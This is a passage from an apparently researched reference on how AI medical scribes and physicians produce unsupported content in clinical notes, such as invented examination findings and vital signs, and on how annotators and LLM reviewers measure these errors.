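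Annotators who search a note for errors from scratch can disagree simply because one of them missed something. Researchers can remove this source of disagreement by showing clinicians a suspected error and asking whether it is real.

According to Fox and colleagues, Bergman, Liu and colleagues did this in *Are automated documentation-error judges fit to measure ambient AI scribes?*, a blinded study posted on the preprint server medRxiv on 17 August 2026. Ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were genuine, and their AC1 was only 0.24. If they answered yes or no, AC1's estimate of chance agreement cannot be higher than one half, so the average pair of clinicians agreed on at most 62% of the flags:

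0.24 + (1 − 0.24) × 0.5 = 0.62

Three of the study's four authors also appear on a preprint that evaluated a vendor. Fox and colleagues note that all of the preprint's authors had ties to that vendor, which may benefit from evidence that error counts are unreliable. But the low agreement is consistent with what Chung and colleagues found among clinicians checking a different kind of text, and it is hard to treat any one clinician's verdict as correct when agreement is low.

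In Fox and colleagues' audit of three commercial scribes, two clinicians judged almost all the proposed errors they checked to be genuine. AI reviewers had proposed the errors and then tried to refute them. A physician co-author, who did not know which errors the reviewers had upheld, judged 29 of 30 genuine. A clinician from outside the study judged all 16 in a separate sample genuine. The two samples included 13 proposed errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians judged all 13 genuine.

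Fox and colleagues point out that these results have two possible explanations. Nearly all the flagged errors may have been real, or clinicians may tend to accept an error once someone has pointed it out. The two clinicians saw different items, so there is no agreement score to help decide between these explanations. Adding deliberately false flags would help, because a clinician who accepted those too would be deferring to the flag.

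Annotators can also disagree about how serious an error is. Fox and colleagues used three grades: critical for errors that could plausibly change care or affect safety, supporting for those that make the record worse without changing what happens next, and peripheral for those with no plausible consequence. In a blind test on 20 facts missing from notes, the physician author chose the same grade as the AI graders for 14 and was one grade away on the other six. The physician also regraded 20 of the errors from the audit and gave four of them a higher grade than the AI had. The outside clinician's grades for a different sample tended to be lower than the AI's.

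Vague terms probably make agreement worse. Suki, a company that sells an ambient scribe, reports in its white paper *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* that raters of 84 paired notes in four specialties could not agree on what counted as a "hallucination". Their consistency also varied with which of two language models had written the note. Suki uses these results to argue against a popular rating form, so it had a reason to emphasize the disagreement. Still, "hallucination" has no fixed meaning, so raters who receive no definition have to choose their own.

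Agreement can be very high when the question is narrow. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used simulated visits to check whether each of 20 known interpreter mistakes had reached the notes of two AI scribes. The raters agreed on 39 of 40 decisions. They knew what to look for and did not have to decide whether it was a mistake.

### When the transcript is wrong

The interpreter study also shows a limit of every design that relies on a transcript. The two scribes carried 55% and 60% of the interpreters' mistakes into their notes. In one example, a patient said they didn't hear well, and the interpreter left this out. An annotator who compared the note only with the interpreter's version would find nothing missing. If an interpreter added a symptom, the same annotator would accept it as supported.

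Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words were the most likely to reach the notes. One scribe repeated 8 out of 10 and the other all 10, compared with 3 and 2 out of 10 for mistakes in interpreting the clinician's words. The clinician's original words were probably in a language the scribes could process, so the scribes would also have had a correct version. An annotator who understands both languages could check the patient's original words too, but only if the transcript includes them.

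Speech recognition can also replace what somebody said with something else. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe in a clinic where the notes were in Dutch. The scribe turned pantoprazole, a drug that reduces stomach acid, into *plantenzorg* ("plant care"), and nebivolol, a heart and blood-pressure drug, into a statement that the patient "reports no fun". The second error probably happened in two stages, with speech recognition mishearing the end of the drug's name as *geen lol* (Dutch for "no fun") and the drafting model then building a sentence around it.

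An annotator would probably notice that "plant care" makes no sense in a list of medications. A wrong drug name that sounds plausible is harder to catch if the note repeats it. If a clinician corrects the name in the note but the transcript still has the error, an annotator comparing the two might mark the correct name as unsupported because it doesn't appear in the transcript.

Researchers can reduce the problem by correcting the transcript before annotation begins. Yim and colleagues transcribed the 66 mock visits with speech-recognition software, then corrected the words and separated the speakers by hand. This takes longer, but it lets annotators catch notes that repeat a recognition error. Annotators who also had the recording could check doubtful words themselves.

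Even the recording may not show what was said. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues used, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and one scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors often give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so a false record of an allergy could lead them to withhold it. In another consultation, the patient's name was inaudible, and a scribe supplied "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

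An annotator can mark both statements as unsupported because nothing in the recording supports either. The name is almost certainly also wrong, but the allergy could be right, since some patients are allergic to aspirin and this one did give an answer. In a real visit, someone would have to ask the patient again or check the earlier record to find out whether the note was right.

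## How many notes contain unsupported statements, and why the counts differ

Published error rates for AI-drafted notes range from about 6% of notes to nearly all of them. The most detailed count is the August 2026 census by Fox and colleagues, who searched the notes of three commercial scribes for errors of every kind, including unsupported statements. They then repeated part of the review with a different instruction to measure how much the instruction affected the result.

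### How the census worked

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three products, which they call Scribes A, B and C. The consultations included 57 recordings from British primary care, in which real clinicians saw actors, and 45 visits from ACI-BENCH. Fox and colleagues wrote the other 40 and planted details that scribes tend to get wrong in 30 of them. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received the transcript and produced two notes per consultation, each from a different template. One consultation is missing for A and B, so there were 565 notes in total.

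A language model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, then searched every note twelve times. Eleven of the searches each looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or an examination that never took place, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them as high or medium importance. The other 7,780 were dropped, and nobody checked whether the model had rated them correctly.

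Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each reviewed every remaining candidate against the full note and transcript, with instructions to refute it if they could defend doing so. Both models upheld 423 candidates, both rejected 4,663, and they disagreed on 812. A third model, GPT-5.4, upheld 195 of the disputed candidates. This left 618 verified findings, about one in ten of the candidates reviewed. Claude Opus 5 was reviewing its own proposals, which might have made it too generous, but it rejected 90.6% of them, while GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3%.

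The 618 findings include repeats, because several searches could find the same error. Fox and colleagues had a model group the findings that a single correction would fix, which gave about 265 distinct errors. A cruder method, which grouped findings with similar descriptions, gave between 352 and 529. Of the 565 notes, 177 had at least one verified error, or 31.3% (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Repeats don't affect this headline figure, because it counts notes. The worst note had 18 findings.

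### What the 31.3% includes

Many of the verified errors were not unsupported statements. Fox and colleagues classified 181 errors as additions, 207 as wrong output, 143 as omissions and 46 as irrelevant or misplaced text. They could not classify the remaining 41.

Additions, such as a name for a patient whose name was inaudible, are the closest match to unsupported content. Wrong output includes both unsupported details, such as a calendar date where the patient said "yesterday", and contradictions of the transcript, such as a note saying that a patient denied swelling when she had reported it.

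The headline figure therefore overstates how many notes had unsupported content that survived the review. Fox and colleagues report that 87 notes (15.4%) had at least one omission. The other 90 flagged notes must have had a different kind of error, and some of the 87 may also have had one. So between 15.9% and 31.3% of all notes had a verified error other than an omission, and some of those errors were contradictions or misplaced text.

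The models used a written rubric to grade the findings and rated 476 of 617 as critical, the highest of the three grades. But the earlier stages had already removed most of the unimportant candidates, so these findings don't reflect the usual mix of errors in a scribe's notes.

The rate also depends on which consultations the census included. Errors appeared in 43.4% of the notes from the British recordings and 28.3% of those from ACI-BENCH, but in 18.3% of the notes from the consultations with planted details and 13.5% of those from the other ten consultations that Fox and colleagues wrote. The planted details therefore did not inflate the overall rate.

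The products also differed, with errors in 21.3% of Scribe A's notes, 40.4% of B's and 42.3% of C's. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because A received a transcript and the others received audio.

None of the scribes had a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities lowers the share of notes with errors to 27.3%. Excluding invented calendar dates as well lowers it to 24.8%, and Scribe B replaces C as the product with the highest rate. Fox and colleagues warn against treating 24.8% as the rate for a scribe connected to patient records. A record might not prevent every error of these two kinds, and it might prevent errors of other kinds.

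Clinicians checked only a small share of the findings. A physician co-author upheld 20 of 21 randomly selected findings, and a clinician from outside the study upheld 12 of 12 others. The one rejected finding concerned when and why a patient had stopped taking a medication, in a passage marked as uncertain in the transcript. With samples this small, the true share of correct findings could be as low as about 76%. The clinicians may also have tended to accept whatever someone had flagged.

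Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for the same consultations, so the census cannot show whether AI scribes make more errors than clinicians. They also ran the review only once, although the models' answers can vary from run to run.

The authors work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems. They advise buyers to ask vendors exactly how they measured their error rates, advice that suits a company in this business. However, they used none of Composo's commercial products in the census, and they published the prompts, the models' verdicts and the transcript evidence for every finding, so others can check much of the work. The scribe products' terms of service prevented them from publishing the notes.

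### The same candidates under a different instruction

For the experiment, Fox and colleagues drew 115 of the notes, which contained 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review every candidate again. They changed only the instruction and kept the notes, transcripts and settings the same.

The original instruction listed grounds for rejecting a candidate, including paraphrase, normal documentation conventions, justified clinical inference and lack of clinical importance. It also told the model to reject when uncertain. The new instruction told the model to uphold anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, "even if it is minor, arguable, or a matter of documentation practice".

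Fox and colleagues call the original instruction strict and the new one lenient, meaning that a candidate has to meet a higher bar to count as an error under the original. The strict standard for supported text, defined earlier, has the opposite effect on the count, because it accepts less text as supported and so more text counts as an error. Fox and colleagues' strict instruction allows inference, since a justified clinical inference is a reason to reject a candidate error.

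The table also shows the original verdicts on the same candidates, which Fox and colleagues had stored separately for each model.

| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld | Upheld per note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% | 2.00 |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% | 1.17 |
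| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% | 8.90 |

Changing the instruction made by far the largest difference. With the new instruction, Claude Opus 5 reversed 902 rejections and still upheld every error it had upheld before. Adding a second reviewer and a tiebreaker raised the share of candidates upheld by only one percentage point, which could be chance.

The choice of model affected the number of flagged notes more than the difference in upheld candidates suggests. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 upheld 8.4 percentage points more candidates than Claude Opus 5 but flagged about twice as many notes. One upheld candidate is enough to flag a note, so a few more can greatly increase the number of flagged notes if they fall in notes that would otherwise have been clean. This also explains the 96.5% figure, because the notes averaged about eleven candidates each, and a reviewer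 who upholds four out of five will find something in almost every note.

Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true share of notes with errors. The strict instruction probably excludes some real errors, because it requires reviewers to reject a candidate when in doubt. Clinicians judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors, which supports this. But those 13 don't represent all the rejections, because they came from a group that the reviewing models had rated as highly important.

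The count under the lenient instruction, however, includes arguable points and matters of documentation practice, which many people would not call errors. It also comes from one model, and GPT-5.5 might have upheld more. Both counts miss any error that none of the twelve searches turned up. No independent list of the errors in these notes exists to check either count against, and anyone who made one would first have to decide what qualifies as an error.

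The instruction affects some kinds of error much more than others. In the full census, the strict reviewers upheld 32.2% of the candidates from the search for wrong doses and measurements and 24.6% from the search for fabricated content. They upheld only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions and 5.2% from the search for text under the wrong heading. A reviewer can check whether a number or a name is in the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned something is a matter of judgment, so a reviewer who has to reject doubtful cases will reject most possible omissions.

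Under the lenient instruction, these differences largely disappeared. In the sampled notes, the share of candidates for text under the wrong heading that were upheld rose from 4.3% to 88.5%. A strict count therefore makes unsupported content look like a larger share of the errors, because it excludes so many candidates of other types.

Vachhani and colleagues found a similar effect in their own company's notes. Counting reasonable inferences as supported cut the flagged rate from 35.2% to 9.1%. Fox and colleagues' experiment covers three products from other companies and separates the effect of the instruction from the effect of the model.

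### Comparing shares of errors

Other researchers have reported what share of the errors they found were additions, omissions or other types. These figures cannot be compared with the 31.3%, which is a share of notes.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial products. Medical residents read scripted visits aloud, then flagged errors in the resulting notes, and two reviewers sorted the errors into types. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave ChatGPT-4, a general chatbot, transcripts of 14 simulated visits with trained actors as patients and asked it to write clinical notes in SOAP format. Two clinical experts had listed the key facts from each visit to serve as the scoring guide. Anderson and colleagues (2025) played 14 simulated visits to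 five scribe platforms and also scored the notes against a guide for each case.

The table shows the results as Fox and colleagues compiled them.

| Share of errors | Fox and colleagues | Biro and colleagues, first product | Biro and colleagues, second product | Kernberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additions | 29.3% | 4% | 11% | 10.5% |
| Wrong output | 33.5% | 6% | 10% | 3.2% |
| Omissions | 23.1% | 83% | 54% | 86.3% |
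| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 7.4% | 6% | 25% | Not counted |
| Not classified | 6.6% | None | None | None |

Anderson and colleagues used different error types. Omissions made up 76.3% of the errors they found. The other 23.7% were either commissions, which combine additions and wrong output, or partly correct statements.

Additions were a much larger share of the errors in the census than in the other studies. One reason is that Fox and colleagues' strict reviewers rejected nearly all the proposed omissions. If they had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabricated content, the omission search would have produced about 315 findings instead of 78, and omissions would have been the most common type. The reviewers also rejected an omission if the missing fact appeared anywhere else in the note. When GPT-5.5, one of the two reviewers, re-read 40 rejected omissions, it gave this reason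 for ten.

The scoring method probably pushed the other results in the opposite direction. The experts worked from a list of facts that the note should contain, which makes missing facts easier to notice than added ones. Some of the numbers are also very small. Biro and colleagues found 66 errors in the first product's notes, so the 4% that were additions amount to about three.

A small share of errors can still mean a lot of additions. Kernberg and colleagues found an average of 23.6 errors per case, of which 10.5%, or about 2.5, were additions. The share is low because they found so many omissions.

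### Comparing shares of notes

Taylor and colleagues' 2024 pilot, like the census, measured the share of notes with at least one error. The physicians reviewed 356 drafts from their own visits and reported hallucinations in 41 (11.5%), omissions in 64 (18%) and accidental inclusions in 33 (9.3%). Accidental inclusions were mistakes about things people did discuss, such as listing a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

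The reported errors include advice about substance abuse that the clinician had not given and an unsupported history of osteoporosis. Only inaccurate statements counted as hallucinations, so the 11.5% leaves out true statements that were not discussed in the conversation. The share of notes with any unsupported content was therefore probably higher.

The physicians had been in the room, but they checked the drafts from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and may have missed errors they would have caught by comparing the drafts with a recording. They had also volunteered to try the software, and most reviewed fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for.

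Altogether, 32% of the drafts had at least one problem, close to the census's 31.3%. The omission rates are also similar, at 18% and 15.4%. The two groups searched for errors and defined them so differently that the agreement could easily be a coincidence.

Even summaries of the same reviews can differ. The abstract of Taylor and colleagues' preprint gives 2.5% as the share of notes with errors that posed a serious risk, but the published article gives 5.3%. Both versions give the same rates for each type of error. In the published article, 2.5% of notes had a serious hallucination, so the abstract's figure may have covered only hallucinations.

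A preprint that Bergman and colleagues posted on 21 August 2026 shows how much the measured error rate can depend on the reviewer. According to Fox and colleagues, it covers 385 simulated consultations in five countries, each with one note by an AI product and one by a clinician. A calibrated automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians without software help found them in 6.2%.

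The clinicians may have missed errors that the software caught, or the software may have flagged things that were not errors, and the two rates alone cannot show which. The clinicians in Bergman and colleagues' other study often disagreed about whether a flagged error was real, so their judgment is not a reliable reference either. Everyone who wrote the August preprint had ties to the vendor whose product they evaluated, but they published the higher rate alongside the lower one.

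Asgari and colleagues' hallucination rate of 1.47% is a share of sentences, so it cannot be compared with these much higher figures.

### How accurate are physicians' own notes?

Error rates for AI scribes are hard to interpret without a comparison to physicians' own notes, which are far from perfect. In the best-known test of those notes, *How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020), actors with concealed audio recorders visited 36 physicians, who did not know which patients were actors. The researchers then compared the notes from 105 visits with the recordings.

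The researchers found 636 errors, and 90% of the notes had at least one. In 455 cases, the physician left out a finding. In the other 181, an average of 1.7 per note, the note contained a finding that, according to the researchers, had not taken place. Some of those 181 may have been real, because an audio recording gives little evidence of what a physician examined without speaking. The 90% also includes notes whose only errors were omissions, so it isn't comparable with the census figure, for which Fox and colleagues' reviewers rejected most omissions.

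Payment may explain some of the additions. American physicians can often charge more for a visit if the note documents more work. In 21 of the 105 visits, the note justified a higher charge than the recording did, and in four it justified a lower one. Physicians documented 40 visits at the second-highest level of a five-level scale, while the recordings supported that level for only 23.

Notes from real visits have a similar problem. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* (2024), Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues filmed 49 visits with 11 clinicians at US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. This group is separate from the one led by Saul Weiner, which ran the study with actors. The clinicians wrote their own notes without scribes, and pairs of reviewers compared the notes with transcripts. Nearly half of the notes contained information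 or observations that the reviewers could not verify.

Michael Weiner and colleagues say they would have expected to find this information in the transcripts, so they do not attribute it simply to older facts from the patient's record. They suspect it came from templates, which at these clinics could insert standard examination findings, or lists of medications and test results from the record. A clinician who did not check the inserted text could easily leave something false in the note. The researchers did not test this explanation by comparing notes with and without templates.

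Nearly half is higher than the 31.3% in the census, but the two studies counted differently, so the gap doesn't show that physicians add more unsupported text than scribes do. Michael Weiner and colleagues counted anything they couldn't verify, while Fox and colleagues counted only errors that remained after an attempt to refute them. Under the lenient instruction, almost all of the sampled scribe notes had errors.

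A fair comparison of AI and physician notes requires the same reviewers to assess both kinds of note for the same visits. Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, using recordings of 97 visits. For each visit, Suki's AI scribe wrote one note, and a physician wrote another using only the recording and its transcript. Two specialists reviewed each note without knowing whether the AI or a physician had written it. They reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes.

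The physicians had not been in the room, so they had no silent examination or patient record to draw on. The hallucinations reported in 20% of their notes must have other sources, such as habitual phrases, inferences that the reviewers did not accept, or mistakes by the reviewers. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucinations, and according to Suki's own white paper, raters cannot agree on what the word means. All the authors had ties to Suki, which makes the result somewhat more convincing, since it is unfavorable to the company's product. But the 11-point gap between the two kinds of note is more informative than either percentage, because any confusion about the definition should have affected both.

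Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five standardized visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them, and the clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' 20.3, according to HealthDay's *Lower quality scores seen for AI versus human generated visit notes*. Palm and colleagues used a version of the same rating form but found almost no difference in overall quality, with physicians' notes scoring 4.25 out of 5 and AI notes 4.20.

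These scores are a poor guide to unsupported content. The form covers qualities such as organization and thoroughness, and the ratings can be unreliable. In a study of 220 emergency department notes that Fox and colleagues cite, two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect match. The notes from the Veterans Affairs clinics averaged 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, although nearly half of them contained text that nobody could verify.

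## Examination findings and vital signs nobody stated

Unsupported examination findings are hard to judge because the doctor may have examined the patient without stating the findings aloud. Telephone consultations remove most of that doubt because the doctor can't see or touch the patient, so nearly any examination finding in the note must be invented or taken from the patient's account.

### Examinations over the telephone

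In their census of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues found notes of telephone consultations that included examination findings. In one consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

The reviewing models upheld 42 findings of this kind, from 10 consultations. Counting repeats only once leaves about 13 distinct errors. Scribe C's notes accounted for 31 findings and Scribe B's for the other 11. The models graded all 42 as critical, the highest grade.

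These numbers don't give an error rate for telephone consultations. Fox and colleagues had no reliable record of which other consultations took place remotely, so nobody knows how many remote consultations Scribes B and C wrote up correctly. Scribe A's notes had no such findings, but it worked from transcripts instead of audio, so it isn't necessarily the safer product.

Fox and colleagues describe the group as history written up as examination, which suggests that much of the text came from what patients reported. Suppose a patient tells her doctor by phone that her forearm is red and itchy. The conversation supports "Reports a red, itchy forearm" but not "Examination: red rash on forearm", because nobody examined her. An annotator who only checks whether the words appear in the transcript would accept both. The next doctor to read the note might mistake the second for a colleague's observation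 and see less reason to examine the arm.

A note can also record a warning as a finding. One note described a rash as non-blanching, meaning that it keeps its color under pressure, which can be a sign of meningitis. According to Fox and colleagues, the patient's rash did blanch, and the description came from a teaching point about meningitis. Both AI reviewers decided this was not an error, but the clinician from outside the study judged that it was and graded it critical.

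All three scribes sometimes recorded planned tests as done, which produced 32 findings from 11 consultations. In one case, the clinician was arranging with reception for an electrocardiogram if a slot was free, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. These findings concern tests, but the same mistake could turn "I'll check your blood pressure next week" into a completed check.

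The true numbers are probably higher, because the reviewers had to reject doubtful cases. They upheld 18 of the 225 candidates (8%) from the search for history written up as examination findings, and 25 of the 552 (4.5%) from the search for plans written as done or possibilities written as definite. The group of 42 is larger than 18 because other searches also found errors of the first kind.

### Unmeasured vital signs and reports from real clinics

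Another 13 findings, from four consultations, concerned values that the notes presented as measured vital signs. Twelve were in Scribe C's notes. In one case, a patient said they had taken their temperature at home and it was 37°C. The note listed 13.7°C among the vital signs, as if someone had measured it during the consultation.

That line contradicts the transcript, and its position in the note wrongly suggests that a clinician measured the temperature. Readers would notice the first error at once, because a patient with a body temperature of 13.7°C could not hold a conversation. Correcting the number to 37°C would make the second error harder to notice, because the reading would then look normal.

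The patients in the census were actors or fictitious, but clinicians have reported similar problems from real visits. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-week trial of an ambient listening scribe in hospital outpatient clinics on Australia's Gold Coast. Of the 100 clinicians with access to the scribe, 43 answered a survey, and 47% of those (about 20 people) reported hallucinations. Their examples included weights and blood pressures that nobody had discussed, as well as drug allergies and smoking status.

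The 47% is the share of clinicians who reported hallucinations, and each could have done so after seeing one bad note in 16 weeks. Only a fifth of them, about four people, said hallucinations were frequent. Memon and colleagues don't report how many mentioned weights or blood pressures. Before the trial, a senior clinician on the project team had compared 18 of the scribe's notes with transcripts and rated them 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination, but 18 notes are too few to rule out an occasional invented reading.

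Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback from physicians in a large American hospital system. Some of the 279 physicians who answered a survey described invented or misrepresented examination findings, and others said that findings were missing. The researchers also analyzed physicians' comments on individual notes. The comments covered 467 of 50,123 visits and came from only 55 of the 470 physicians, one of whom wrote 151 of them. Dai and colleagues treat the reports as signs that a problem exists, because many physicians may correct an error without reporting it.

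Evaluators found invented findings when they tested AI scribes for Ontario's doctors, a test covered in the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026). According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, 9 of the 20 systems produced hallucinations. One note said "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. A reader would take the phrase to mean that someone had looked for a lump, by hand or with a scan, and found none.

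### Templates and other possible causes

The clearest evidence about causes is a Microsoft help page, *How to edit default customizable templates*, which describes how to make the company's scribe, Dragon Copilot, insert a clinician's standard examination text "even when that body system wasn't discussed". The clinician puts a short command at the top of the template and writes the standard text for each part of the body. In Microsoft's example, the software enters "Normal" for general appearance and "Within normal limits" for vital signs if the recording contains nothing about them.

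With this setting, the model can produce an unsupported blood pressure statement just by following the template. The clinician may intend to correct any wrong lines, and Microsoft tells users to review every note. But if the clinician forgets, the note will state that the vital signs were normal even if nobody measured them.

Another Microsoft example does the opposite and has the software delete the row for the head, face and eyes if the recording contains no findings for them. This is safer than the first template, but the software can still add detail. If the findings are unremarkable, it enters a stock phrase that includes "PERRLA", short for pupils that are equal, round and reactive to light and accommodation. So if a doctor says only that the head and eyes look fine, the note may record a pupil test that the doctor never mentioned.

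This page shows that templates can produce normal findings by design. It doesn't show how many clinicians use the feature, or whether templates caused the errors found by Fox and colleagues, who don't describe the templates that Scribes B and C used.

Other explanations are less certain. Memon and colleagues suggest that hallucinations may come from poorly worded instructions clinicians wrote to customize their notes. Staff did find customization difficult, but the researchers report no comparison of customized and standard notes. Maxim Topaz, lead author of *Beyond human ears*, gave a more general explanation in an interview published by The Hospitalist, saying that AI tools tend to "fill gaps with plausible-sounding language". This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, though it fits the way language models generate text.

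Training data may also contribute. Notes by human scribes often include examination text with no basis in the recorded conversation, so a model trained on them may learn to add normal findings of its own. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same model the same telephone transcript several times, changing only the template, and counting the invented findings. None of these researchers did this.

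An annotator who compares a note with the transcript can often tell where the note's words came from, such as the patient's description of a rash, but can't tell why the software moved them into the examination section.

### How an annotator decides

For each finding, an annotator can check whether someone stated it during the visit, whether the clinician dictated it afterwards, and whether the examination was possible. The table applies these checks to invented examples.

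| In the recording | In the note | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor says "your lungs sound clear" | Lungs clear | Supported |
| The doctor dictates "abdomen soft" after the patient leaves | Abdomen soft | Supported, if the annotator has the dictation |
| The doctor says "let me listen to your lungs" and gives no result | Lungs clear | The examination has some basis, but the result has none under a strict standard |
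| The patient says she measured 150/90 at home | Blood pressure 150/90, under vital signs | The number is supported, but not as a reading from this visit |
| The doctor says "I'd like to check your knee next time" | Knee examined, no swelling | Unsupported, and in conflict with the plan |
| A telephone call with no mention of the abdomen | Abdomen soft, not tender | Unsupported, and almost certainly false as a finding from this visit |

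The second row depends on which recordings the annotator receives. Dragon Copilot lets clinicians add a recording to a visit, including one where only the clinician speaks. If the annotator receives only the conversation with the patient, every finding stated only in the added recording will look invented.

In the fourth row, deleting the whole line would lose a reading the patient did give. Moving the reading to the history and labeling it as a home measurement would keep the information and correct its source, but a program that can only delete marked text can't do this.

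It can also be unclear whether an examination was possible. Over the telephone, a doctor can hear that a patient is short of breath or speaks in full sentences. On a video call, the doctor can see a rash but can't feel whether it is raised. Annotators also dispute phrases such as "in no acute distress", since a clinician can form that impression without a formal examination.

In one consultation in the census, both AI reviewers rejected a candidate error about skin examination findings on the grounds that the visit had included more than history-taking, but the outside clinician judged it a real error. Their disagreement was partly about what had happened in the visit, which is hard to determine from a transcript alone.

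### Examinations performed in silence

In the invented shoulder visit from the start of this reference, the doctor finds the patient's neck normal but doesn't say so. Deleting "neck supple, not tender" from the draft as unsupported would remove a true finding.

Leaving the line in is also a problem, because the scribe could just as easily have written it if the doctor had never examined the neck, or had found it stiff. The doctor can tell whether the line is correct when reviewing the draft, but people who later use the note in a research collection usually can't.

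Doctors can avoid the problem by stating their findings aloud. In a quick guide to its scribe DAX Copilot, Nuance (2024) tells clinicians to "Describe exam actions & findings". In KFF Health News' *Doctors Increasingly See AI Scribes in a Positive Light. But Hiccups Persist*, Dina Capalongo, a primary care doctor in Pennsylvania, says she now does this so the scribe can document her examinations. For instance, she may mention that there is no bruit while listening to the arteries in a patient's neck.

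Saying examination findings aloud can distress the patient. Genevieve Melton-Meaux, a colon and rectal surgeon at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that patients may be anxious during an uncomfortable examination, and that hearing things they don't understand can make it worse. She keeps such findings in mind and records them after the visit. This gives the note a proper source without frightening the patient, but she has to remember the findings and remember to record them.

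Clinicians reviewing drafts may also not remember what happened in the consultation. One doctor in the Gold Coast trial found a long passage of unexpected text in a note and couldn't recall the whole consultation well enough to know "whether it actually happened or not happened". The doctor also said that checking everything could take as long as writing the note. If a clinician can't remember whether they felt a patient's neck, other people probably can't confirm it from an audio recording.

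Routine narration would also make it safer to delete findings the doctor never stated. An unstated finding in the draft is probably invented if the doctor normally describes every examination aloud, but it is much more likely to be true if the doctor usually works in silence.

### What observers saw physicians do

Physicians also document examinations they may not have performed. In the study by Berdahl and colleagues, observers confirmed only 53.2% of the body systems that emergency physicians documented examining, even though the observers could see silent examinations, which annotators with a transcript cannot.

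The physicians had agreed to be observed but thought the researchers were studying how they spent their time. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who had trained with a standard checklist and scored above 97% on a video test. They recorded each maneuver, and the researchers credited it to every relevant body system. Feeling the bones of the neck, for instance, counted as an examination of both the neck and the musculoskeletal system.

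The researchers checked only text that implied something an observer could see. They included "lungs clear to auscultation," because it means the physician used a stethoscope, but excluded "respirations unlabored." After this exclusion, the notes documented examinations of 1,429 body systems. The observers confirmed 760 of these, leaving 669 unconfirmed, or nearly four per patient.

The table shows how many of the documented examinations the observers could not confirm. The unconfirmed ones were concentrated in body parts that had little to do with the visit.

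| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen, genitals and urinary system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat problem | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Chest pain or shortness of breath | 22 of 26 (85%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 13 of 39 (33%) |
| Abdominal, genital or urinary problem | 27 of 33 (82%) | 8 of 45 (18%) | 3 of 55 (5%) |

For patients with abdominal pain, then, physicians had almost always performed the abdominal examinations they documented, but usually had not performed the throat examinations they documented. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, deleting an abdominal finding that nobody stated aloud from a physician's own note would usually remove a record of something the physician did.

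That reasoning is less reassuring for a scribe's draft. Berdahl and colleagues checked whether physicians had performed an examination, but not whether the documented result was correct. If a scribe adds a guessed "abdomen soft, not tender" to the note of a patient with abdominal pain, the doctor may have examined the abdomen but felt something different. Abnormal findings are also most likely in the part of the body the patient came in about, so a stock normal finding can do the most harm there.

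The 53.2% may be too low, partly because the student observers could have missed subtle maneuvers. The sample may also be somewhat biased. Three of the original twelve physicians withdrew after learning the study's real purpose, citing privacy, and the study left out their patients' visits. All nine who remained came from one training program.

The observers confirmed about the same share of the examinations in visits with a human scribe (53.6%) as in visits without one (52.8%). However, all the scribes worked at just one of the two hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals could have hidden an effect. Berdahl and colleagues name templates and other automatically inserted text as a possible cause of the inaccuracies, but could not test this.

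A physician writing in Medical Economics (2026) reports that he sent his wife to a surgeon about a hernia at her navel, and the surgeon's note documented a complete physical examination, including her breasts. She told him the surgeon had only asked her to lift her shirt, confirmed the hernia and sent her to the front desk to schedule a repair. An annotator with a transcript of the visit could have traced the hernia to the surgeon's words and marked the rest of the examination as unsupported, but only someone in the room could have confirmed that the breast examination never took place.

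## Treatment reasoning and diagnoses the doctor did not voice

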